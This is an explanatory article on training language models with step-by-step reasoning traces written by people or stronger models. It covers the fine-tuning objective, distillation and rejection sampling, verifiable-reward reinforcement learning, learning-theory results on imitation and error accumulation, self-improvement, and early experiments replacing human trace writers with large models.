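# Training language models on reasoning traces written by people or stronger models, and the effort to do without them

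## What reasoning-trace training is and what it needs from its supervisor

Reasoning-trace training teaches a large language model to solve problems step by step. Developers give the model questions paired with worked solutions, in which the intermediate steps come before the final answer, and adjust the model until it tends to write such solutions itself. The intermediate steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. At first people wrote the traces, and later developers turned mostly to more capable models. Either way, the method requires a supervisor that can already solve the training problems, and for the hardest problems such a supervisor may be expensive, off limits or nonexistent. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly tried to reduce this dependence.

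### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the end of the sequence and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable.

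Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, gives the example of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

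Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example consists of a prompt and a response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token. Lambert points out that the loss function, the number that training minimizes, is the same as in pretraining. The data and a few settings are different. Developers leave the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. They also lower the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment to the model. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. One or two passes over the examples are standard.

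Training a model on the steps of a solution can make its final answers much more accurate, as an early OpenAI paper showed. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems with written solutions, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, then 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each. After fine-tuning on solutions like this one, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems. When the researchers fine-tuned it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. Each token a model generates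 depends on the tokens before it, so a model that writes out the steps can use each result in the next step, while one that answers directly has no written intermediate results to use.

Adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" to a question can get a model to write a reasoning trace without any training. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the field moved from prompting to fine-tuning because a prompt works only while it is in use and its results are unstable. Fine-tuning builds step-by-step reasoning into the model's parameters.

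### The training objective

Let x be the question and y the response, which is the trace followed by the answer, cut into tokens y₁ to y_T. For one example, the loss in the standard objective that Yu and colleagues set out is

L = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

and training minimises the average of this quantity over all the examples. P is the probability that the model gives to a token of the response when it has the question and all earlier tokens of the response in front of it. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the sum, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The less probable the token, the more it adds.

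For example, the question might be "pens cost $2 for 3; what do 12 cost?" and the response might have three steps. The model currently assigns these steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the steps before it.

| Step of the response | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| The answer is 8 dollars | 0.9 | 0.11 |
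| Whole response | 0.36 | 1.02 |

The loss is about 1.02. Each step is several tokens, but the probability of a step is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so adding up the loss by step or by token gives the same total. Most of the loss comes from the first step, the decision to count packs, after which the remaining steps are fairly predictable.

A training update computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) works through one such update, which raises the probability of the target token and lowers the probability of other tokens in that position. The push on the target token's score is proportional to one minus its current probability. If each step of the pens example were a single token, the push would be 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the last. After the update,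 the three probabilities might be 0.6, 0.82 and 0.91, which would lower the loss to about 0.80.

Nothing in the training formula depends on whether a step is true. If the training set included a trace that multiplied 12 by 2 and concluded 24 dollars, that trace would gain probability just as a correct one would. A correct alternative (one pen costs two thirds of a dollar, so 12 cost 8) would lose some because it is not the response in the training set. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes standard SFT as pushing probabilities uniformly toward the training set. Any quality control therefore has to happen before training, in the choice of examples.

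The other is that an update on the pens question also changes the model's responses to other questions, because all its predictions draw on the same parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) separates this influence into terms, one of which measures how similarly two inputs act on the model's parameters. Roughly, the more similar they are in this respect, the more an update on the first changes the prediction for the second. An update on pens may therefore help with the price of 15 apples. Training is meant to produce this effect, so that the model can answer questions it was not trained on.

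### How developers collect traces

Developers start with a set of problems, preferably ones with known answers. They then obtain reasoning traces for these problems, discard those that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tune the model on the rest.

When a model writes the traces, the procedure is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from material produced by a teacher model. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual method. The teacher writes a trace and an answer for each question, and the pair enters the training set only if the answer matches the known one. The student then minimises the same loss as above on the remaining examples.

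In the older form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token as well as its text, so it also learns which tokens the teacher nearly chose. Work on reasoning mostly does not use these probabilities, and Kajitsuka and colleagues give two practical reasons. Companies often do not reveal the probabilities of their proprietary models, and models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not correspond.

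Teachers make mistakes, so a single attempt per problem would leave many problems without a usable trace. Developers therefore often sample several attempts and keep the good ones, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more attempts per prompt, sampled with enough randomness to differ. Fewer attempts can be enough, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the technical report of a model that reasons about images for agents in the physical world, describes a run with four candidate traces per question.

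Sorting good attempts from bad takes a verifier, a procedure that judges whether an answer is right. In mathematics, the verifier can be a few lines of code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, describes having the model put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule can find it and compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. In formal mathematics, a proof checker tests whether a proof is valid. A verifier can also be a trained model. Cobbe and colleagues trained one to estimate the probability that a GSM8K solution was correct, and used it to pick the highest-rated of 100 attempts.

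Checking the final answer is easy, but it can miss bad reasoning. Suppose a teacher writes that 12 pens make 4 packs and that 12 − 4 = 8, so the pens cost 8 dollars. If 8 dollars is the right answer, the example passes even though the reasoning is nonsense. Cobbe and colleagues noted this problem in their own data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* addresses it by using a second model to score each trace for coherence, repetition and whether its steps are based on what is in the image, and then rejecting the weak traces.

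The filter also leaves only the problems that the teacher managed to solve, so the teacher's ability limits the range of problems in the training set as well as the quality of the traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues observe that a stronger teacher yields more examples, and harder ones, from the same list of questions.

### Learning from attempts, and counting successes

Reinforcement learning puts the verifier inside the training loop. In Lambert's summary, the model produces several answers to each of many questions, training makes the correct ones more probable, and the cycle repeats over the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. When the reward comes from an automatic check, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nobody has to write traces, because the model produces its own and training reinforces those that lead to correct answers. However,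 the model must already be able to solve some of the problems. It learns from differences between attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Many developers therefore select problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

Training is on-policy when the student learns from text it produced, and off-policy when it learns from anyone else's text, as in SFT on traces from a teacher or a person. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. Self-distillation falls somewhere between the two. The teacher is the same model as the student but gets extra help, such as the correct answer, a document or feedback on a failed attempt, and the student learns to work without that help.

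To compare such methods, researchers need problems whose answers a program can mark. GSM8K is one source, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a much harder one. AIME is a three-hour exam of 15 questions for American school students who have done well in an earlier round, and even in that group the median score in 2026 was 6. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking trivial and lucky guesses rare. Each question is worth almost 7 percentage points, so a single run is a poor measure and it is better to average over repeated attempts.

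The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 10% success rate per attempt, that chance is about 81% at k = 16. Pass@k therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems when k is small, and whether it can solve them at all when k is large.

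Accuracy on a single attempt and success within k attempts can move in opposite directions during training. Cobbe and colleagues, who called the second measure test@N, fine-tuned a model on GSM8K for 100 passes over the data. Single-attempt accuracy improved more or less throughout, but success within 100 attempts peaked in the first few passes and then fell, because the model had become overconfident and its attempts covered too few different solutions. A claim that a method "improves reasoning" therefore needs to include the value of k.

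### Three things a supervisor may supply

In this field, a supervisor is the person, other model or automatic checker that supplies the training signal. Supervision can include the problems, the means of checking answers, and the traces, and these may come from different sources.

People supplied the problems, answers and traces for GSM8K. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors then solved them, and a problem went into the dataset only if the two answers agreed. The written solutions are the traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues take problems and answers from an existing dataset, and the teacher adds only the traces. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* takes its traces from an earlier version of the model itself, after a round of reinforcement learning, so only the questions and the judging are left to outside supervision.

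These roles place very different demands on the supervisor. Whoever writes a correct trace must be able to solve the problem, so this role needs a supervisor that can already solve the training problems better than the model in training. An answer key requires less, because someone only has to have found the answer once, by any means, and need not explain it. A test suite requires even less, since it can check a program that nobody has written yet. Lambert recalls that the inventors of the term RLVR first planned to use the term "ground truth" rewards but dropped it because, in programming, a checking function can accept many different solutions without anyone having the one true answer.

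Posing problems is in a sense the easiest part, but a useful problem has to be neither trivial nor hopeless for the model being trained. GSM8K was designed to challenge the large models of 2021 without being intractable for them. As models improve, someone has to keep supplying harder problems.

The available supervision largely determines which method a developer can use. *On the Generalization of SFT* notes that SFT is the only viable choice when there are good traces but no failed examples or source of reward. A developer with problems and a verifier but no traces can use the model's own attempts instead, provided that some of them succeed. A developer with only problems has to find some substitute for a check on whether answers are correct.

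### DeepSeek's two complaints

The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* contains two complaints about training on human reasoning traces, and much of the later debate turns on them.

First, human traces do not scale, because a person has to write each one. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would probably need at least a hundred times more training data to solve 80% of GSM8K by fine-tuning alone. That would have meant some 750,000 school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. The estimate is for 2021 models, but prices for human work have not fallen since. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of having a person judge which of two responses is better at a dollar or more, compared with less than a cent for a model. Writing a worked solution to a hard problem takes far longer than making such a comparison.

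The second complaint, made by the DeepSeek researchers, is that training models to replicate human thinking leaves their performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and keeps them from exploring better routes that no human would take. They add that human traces bring human cognitive biases with them. The worry about a cap comes from the training objective. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the response in the training set, so the objective doesn't reward a shorter or cleverer solution. Whether this limits what the model can solve is a question for theory.

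Solving the cost problem may not remove the cap. A stronger model can write traces for a fraction of a cent, but if the cap exists, it would then be set by that model's ability instead of the human writers' ability. DeepSeek proposed dropping the supplied traces, at least for the first version of its model, and rewarding only a correct final answer in the required format.

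## Theory: what a model can learn by imitating reasoning

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs before its predictions become reliable. Theorists have proved that showing a learner the steps of a solution can make an otherwise infeasible learning problem easy. This helps explain why training on reasoning traces works and why it is hard to do without, since some person or model has to know the steps. Whether the student can outperform that teacher depends largely on what else it learns from.

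### Why showing the steps helps

In one puzzle, a learner sees strings of 32 bits, each labeled "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in 16 of the positions. The learner isn't told which 16. A guess that gets 15 of the positions right predicts the label no better than a coin toss, because the one wrong position makes the prediction wrong half the time. The learner therefore can't work toward the answer by small improvements, which is how neural networks learn.

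Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, showed that intermediate steps make the puzzle much easier to learn. In their training examples, the string is followed by the parity (odd or even) of the first two hidden bits, then of the next two, and so on. Further steps combine these results in pairs until only the answer remains, so each step depends on just two earlier values. They proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time, can learn the puzzle from such examples with a number of training updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Without the steps, its error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially. The result without steps holds for gradient descent on the full data, but other researchers have found specially built starting points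 from which stochastic gradient descent succeeds. Wies, Levine and Shashua also trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on the 32-bit puzzle. It learned the puzzle easily with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

The proof extends beyond parity to any function that can be computed in polynomial time. Such a computation can be laid out as a circuit of simple logic gates, so a network can learn the function from traces that list each gate's output as a step. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can learn all of these functions from questions and answers alone. A cipher, for example, is easy to compute with the key, but it is designed so that someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't work out the rule.

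Even a very weak model can learn complex functions from the right traces. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which score each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far. A linear predictor cannot compute whether two bits differ in a single step. But Malach proved that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a set of traces from which a linear predictor learns to approximate it. In an experiment, a 775-million-parameter network without attention layers (the component that defines a transformer) was trained on traces and learned to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer.

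Malach proposes measuring the burden of supplying such traces as "length complexity", the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs to see to learn a given task. For parity puzzles, a richer class of predictors needs fewer intermediate tokens but more examples or computation.

### How many examples

In Malach's analysis, every position in the trace has its own predictor. To keep the chance of an error anywhere in a trace of T steps below ε, each predictor's error has to be below ε/T, so longer traces require more examples. Real language models use the same parameters at every step. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) included this in their framework and studied how the number of examples needed grows with T.

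Their answer depends on the VC dimension d, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and minor terms, a learner that wants an error rate below ε needs about

- d · T / ε examples if it sees only questions and answers
- d · log T / ε examples if it also sees the traces.

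With d = 50 and T = 1,000, the numerators are 50,000 and about 350. Joshi and colleagues call the linear growth "extremely disappointing", and prove that it is unavoidable for some classes of rules.

The difference comes from how many partial solutions the learner has to consider. Suppose each token is a 0 or a 1. A trace shows which T partial solutions the rule passed through, so m examples involve mT partial solutions. Without the trace, any of up to 2ᵀ sequences could lie between question and answer, so m examples involve up to m · 2ᵀ. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of these counts, and the logarithm of 2ᵀ is proportional to T.

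Two papers tightened the result. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that with traces the number of examples need not depend on T, although their bound contains a constant that can be exponentially large in d. Without traces, they found that the number can grow with T at almost any rate from not at all to linearly, depending on the class of rules. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, removed the large constant with bagging, an old technique that trains several models on random resamples of the traces and lets them vote on each token. For T = 1,000 and 95% confidence, 16 models are enough. A single model that fits every training trace may still need the extra factor of log T, because it has to be right at all steps at once. Voting only requires most of the models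 to be right at each step, so different models can be wrong at different steps.

| Analysis | Growth with trace length T, answers only | Growth with T, traces shown |
|---|---|---|
| Malach, separate predictor per step | not treated | roughly linear |
| Joshi and colleagues, one shared predictor | at most linear | at most logarithmic |
| Hanneke and colleagues | almost any rate from none to linear | none |
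| Altabaa and colleagues, vote of several models | not treated | none, with a near-optimal number of examples |

The number of examples needed may matter less than the difficulty of the search. In the 32-bit puzzle, there are about 600 million possible sets of hidden positions. Each labeled string rules out about half of the remaining sets, so about 30 or 40 strings are enough in principle to identify the right one, even without any steps. The difficulty is searching through 600 million candidates. When the steps are visible, the learner can look for one pair of positions at a time, and there are only 496 pairs.

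Joshi and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any finite class of rules, their basic guarantee is the same with or without traces, but learning can take much more computation without them. Their example is a rule that repeatedly adds up the most recent bits with fixed weights and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. With traces, finding the weights is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Without traces, no method can learn the rule in polynomial time, under an assumption that follows from the security of RSA encryption.

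That hardness result also applies to a learner that writes its own traces and checks only the final answer, as in RLVR, because the check provides no information beyond what the correct answers would. But the theorem is about a learner that must be able to learn every rule in the class. RLVR can still work in practice because the model starts with knowledge from pretraining, and the useful rules may already be easy for it to find.

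All of these bounds idealize the supervisor by assuming that a rule the learner can represent generates every trace, without mistakes or randomness, and that each question has exactly one right output. Hanneke and colleagues note that the single-output assumption suits yes-or-no questions better than proofs, since a theorem can have several valid proofs. The trace also has to contain the steps that make the problem easy. Wies and colleagues used a number of steps proportional to the length of the string, and left open whether a few would be enough. People skip steps they find obvious when they write solutions, so a real trace may omit the steps the learner needs.

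### How errors accumulate

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

A model trained on reasoning traces may make more mistakes when it solves problems alone than its accuracy in training suggests. In training, it predicts each step from a correct beginning written by a person or stronger model. When it works alone, it continues from its own text. After a mistake, that text may be unlike anything in the training set, which makes further mistakes more likely.

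Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this problem for programs that learn to play video games by copying an expert. Suppose a student errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and that a bad step costs at most 1. Over T steps, the student's expected total cost is then at most

cost of the expert + T²ε.

The square arises because the student has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability at most ε, and that mistake can lead to up to T wrong steps. After it, the student may be in situations the expert never visited, where its training guarantees nothing, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

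For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, a student that always stayed in the expert's situations would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound allows 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a simple sequence-prediction task in which the expected number of mistakes, with the same figures, is about 4.7, nearly half the bound.

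Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains the student on the situations its own actions lead to. The student first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then acts by itself while the expert records the right action at each step. These corrections join the training set, the student trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost falls from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again be roughly T²ε.

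On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model evaluates text that the student wrote, applies the same idea to language models. It requires more of the teacher than ordinary trace writing does, because the teacher must be available throughout training and be able to continue from the student's muddled partial solutions as well as from its own clean ones.

How serious the problem is depends on what counts as failure. The quadratic bound is for tasks in which failure is counted at every step, such as driving, where a car that leaves the road and stays off it fails at every later step. In a math problem, usually only the final answer counts. Wies and colleagues use the fact that a wrong answer requires at least one wrong step, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, or Tε. This bound is linear in T, but for 100 steps with a 1% error rate it is 100%,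 which guarantees nothing.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further and argued that plain imitation had an undeserved bad reputation. ("Behavior cloning" is the robotics term for supervised training on an expert's actions.) Earlier analyses counted wrong actions one step at a time. Foster and colleagues instead analyzed the logarithmic loss, the one that SFT minimizes, and treated each demonstration as a single object. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

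reward of expert − reward of student ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of different students that training could produce. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then R = 1, and the length of the solution does not appear in the formula.

The 37% calculation is still correct, but it assumes the error rate per step stays the same as the solution gets longer. In the setting of Foster and colleagues, the steps share parameters, so a longer demonstration also provides more evidence about them. The guarantee covers the chance of any deviation in the whole solution, so for a given number of demonstrations, the guaranteed error rate per step shrinks as the number of steps rises. They also proved that querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this bound in general. In their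 experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between student and expert did not grow with the length of the task. Results for text generation were mostly similar, though they described them as more "nuanced".

Training on reasoning traces routinely breaks two of the conditions behind this bound. The student has to be able to represent the expert exactly, but developers often distill a large model into a small one that can't. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may be one reason querying the expert helps in practice. The expert also has to be predictable, but neither people nor language models write the same solution each time. When the expert's output varies randomly, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many traces instead of twice as many. When each step carries its own reward, the number of traces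 needed again grows with the square of the length.

### Whether a student can exceed its supervisor

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a student with unlimited data that copies its experts perfectly can never outperform the best of them. If each expert contributes equally, the student answers each question like an expert picked at random, so its score is the average of theirs. For example, experts who score 60%, 70% and 80% yield a student that scores 70%, 10 points below the best expert. This is the simplest form of the DeepSeek researchers' cap.

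The proof assumes that the student samples from the probabilities it has learned. In practice, developers can lower the sampling temperature, which makes a model favor its most probable outputs more strongly. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to a majority vote among the experts. If three chess players each find the best move 60% of the time and blunder in different ways, a model that copies them perfectly also finds it 60% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it does so almost every time. The vote works even if only one player knows the best move and the other two choose at random among 20 legal moves. The best move then has a probability of about 37%, compared with 3% for each other move.

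The researchers tested this on human games from the chess server Lichess. They trained small transformers on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, without telling the models the rules or the ratings. At a temperature near zero, the 1,000 and 1,300 models played at roughly 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot. The 1,500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the stronger players' moves, which left fewer individual errors for a vote to cancel.

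Averaging can only remove mistakes that people make in different ways. If most of the trace writers share a misconception, a low temperature makes the student repeat it more consistently. With a single teacher model, the gain may also be illusory, because the developer could have lowered the teacher's temperature instead. Zhang and colleagues write that their effect is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise, and that extending the theory to reasoning would require dropping its assumption that test conditions match training conditions.

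Rejection sampling is another way for a student to exceed its teacher's average performance. The student trains only on traces with right answers, so it copies a better distribution than the teacher's own, but the improvement comes from the answer key used to select those traces.

A student might also combine what different supervisors know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways for a model to surpass its sources: removing their errors, selecting the right source's skill for each case, and generalizing to skills that the data do not directly show. In the paper's simulations with artificial experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped models do this.

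Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, study what a model needs in order to recombine skills. They treat a trace as a chain of local operations, such as substituting one expression into another, and choices about which earlier result to use next. Traces supply both kinds of component, but if each question comes with one standard solution, the student always sees the same components together and may never learn to use them separately. Kong and colleagues prove that training on traces alone cannot determine what the student does outside the solutions shown, because different underlying rules would produce the same training data.

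Reinforcement learning can separate the components only if the model already uses the helpful step in some of its attempts and those attempts succeed more often than the rest. Suppose the step appears in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 20% without it. The step then appears in about 22% of successful attempts, so reinforcing successes makes it more common. If the model never takes the step, no amount of this training will introduce it.

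### Imitation and verification as answers get longer

Developers increasingly let models write long traces before answering, and call the computation this takes test-time compute. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) asked how imitation and verification compare as this budget grows. One learner imitates n correct traces from an expert. The other instead samples n traces from its own base model and receives a score for each. Both can write up to H tokens per problem. A model earns one point for every token left in the budget once it has found a correct solution, so faster solutions score higher.

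If H is the token budget and n is the number of traces, then in the worst case the imitator falls short of the expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√n, while the learner with verification falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these terms are 100 and 1, ignoring constants. When H and n grow together, the gap between the two methods grows as √H.

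The result requires two properties of the base model. First, its correct solutions must vary a lot in how many tokens they take, which Setlur and colleagues call heterogeneity. An imitator then has to reproduce a wide spread of solutions, including slow ones, and its error falls only at the 1/√n rate that Foster and colleagues found for unpredictable experts. Second, the base model must have a reasonable chance of producing traces clearly better than its own average, which the verifier can then pick out. Setlur and colleagues call this anti-concentration, and they found both properties in the pretrained models they examined. In experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, imitation did worse as the variety of solutions increased, and its disadvantage grew with the token budget.

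The theorem applies less broadly to strong teachers than the paper's title suggests. It requires the expert to stay statistically close to the base model, which Setlur and colleagues justify by noting that training on very unfamiliar traces tends to work badly. This excludes the case where distillation is most attractive, when the teacher can use methods the student would almost never use. The learner with verification is also still supervised by whoever scores its traces.

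### What improvement without a better supervisor requires

Without an outside verifier, a model can try to judge its own work. Whether that helps depends on the generation-verification gap, the central quantity in *Mind the Gap* (2024), a study of self-improvement in language models. Let J(π) be the average quality of a model π's answers, such as the share that are correct. Let π_v be the distribution that results from reweighting the model's answers according to a verifier's scores, for example by throwing out those it rejects. Then

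gap = J(π_v) − J(π).

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and when it checks them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 32% of all its answers are right and accepted, and 18% are wrong and accepted, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between the accepted answers and all answers is 24 percentage points, and training on the accepted answers could move the model's accuracy toward 64%. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and the training would bring no benefit.

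This kind of self-improvement relies on checking being easier than solving. This is true of many problems, such as factorization, where multiplying two numbers to confirm the answer is much easier than finding the factors. But some answers are about as hard to check as to find. Checking the date of an obscure battle from memory, for example, takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Setlur and colleagues' theorem does not need this assumption because their learner receives true scores from outside.

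The gap also tends to close. If the model's check always gives the same result for the same answer, filtering a second time removes nothing, because the wrong answers that remain are the ones the check accepts. Further progress has to come from new answers or a better check. In a real model, the same parameters often produce both the answer and the check, so a misconception that causes an error may also keep the model from detecting it.

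*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes a related process called sharpening, in which training or sampling shifts a base model toward the responses that it scores highest itself. In symbols, the ideal sharpened model answers a question x with

the response y that maximizes r_self(y | x),

where r_self, the self-reward, is computed from the model alone. A simple choice is the logarithm of the probability that the base model assigns to the whole response. Sharpening then means finding the model's most probable complete solution.

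Finding the most probable complete response is harder than picking the most probable token at each step. Suppose a model starts an algebra problem by factoring with probability 0.6 and by substituting with probability 0.4. After factoring, it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each of those solutions has a probability of 0.2. After substituting, it has only one, so that solution has a probability of 0.4. Choosing token by token leads to factoring, although the most probable complete solution begins with substitution. In this sense a model can have what the paper calls "hidden knowledge", meaning that its own scores would identify a good response but finding that response takes a lot of computation. Training on the responses found by such a search lets the model produce them directly.

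Sharpening improves accuracy only if the responses a model is most confident in are also the best ones. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a dozen wrong answers have 5% each, perfect sharpening raises accuracy from 40% to 100%. But if a single wrong answer has 45%, perfect sharpening lowers accuracy from 40% to zero. Before sharpening, 16 attempts at that problem would almost certainly have included the right answer, and afterwards none would. Like long fine-tuning on GSM8K, sharpening can therefore improve accuracy on a single attempt while lowering pass@k for large k.

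As in RLVR, the model also has to produce some good responses itself. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to find a correct solution. That is ten attempts when p is 0.1, but a billion when p is one in a billion, which is beyond any normal training budget. A single trace from someone who already knows the solution provides a correct example, whatever the value of p.

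## Experiments on who writes the trace: people, stronger models, weaker models

Theorists treat a supervisor as a source of correct steps and say little about who writes them, but in experiments the writer matters. Researchers have trained student models on traces from people, from much larger models and from smaller ones, and compared the results. The most capable writer does not always produce the best student. Small students usually learn more from a model's traces than from human ones, and the smallest can do worse with a strong teacher than with a modest one. A student can also improve a great deal by copying a teacher no better than itself.

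### Traces written by people

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, built a set of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra questions with written explanations, called rationales. They began with 34,202 questions like those in practice material for graduate admission tests, then paid crowd workers to write another 70,318. Each worker saw five questions, picked one and wrote a similar question with its own explanation. The quality was uneven because some workers changed little more than the numbers and others copied problems from websites.

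The learner was a small recurrent network, very different from a modern language model. It wrote an explanation word by word and could call on 22 built-in operations, such as multiplication, to fill in the numbers. It picked the right option out of five for 36.4% of the test questions. Guessing gives 20%, and standard networks trained on the same explanations did no better than guessing. Most of the problems it solved took only one or two operations. Even so, it failed altogether without the explanations, because it had too many possible calculations to search through.

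Cobbe and colleagues criticized this dataset for its templated problems and poorly checked solutions, and designed GSM8K to avoid both faults. They hired freelancers on Upwork to write the first thousand problems, then worked with the data-labeling company Surge AI to collect the rest. They asked the writers to explain their work as fully as possible, in their own style. The writers also had some help from GPT-3, which generated seed questions they could use, change or ignore. Other contractors then checked the answers, but a second check on a sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of the problems.

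At the time, further progress from human traces alone looked impractical. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend across model sizes and estimated that a model fine-tuned on all of GSM8K would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model, to solve 80% of the test problems. They called the extrapolation naive, and it did not hold. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on problems from outside GSM8K, and it solved 82%. The forecast was based on the pretraining and traces of 2021, and both have changed since. GSM8K is now too easy to be useful for ranking leading models, although researchers still use it to test small ones.

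### Large models take over the writing

In 2022 and 2023, several groups replaced the human writers with large language models. Ho and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), had the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solve training questions step by step, kept the solutions with right answers and fine-tuned much smaller models on them. The smaller models improved more when trained on several different traces per question instead of one. Magister and colleagues, in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), trained an 11-billion-parameter model on traces from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which raised the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K from 8% to 22%. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model had reached 20.6% after training on human solutions, but the two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

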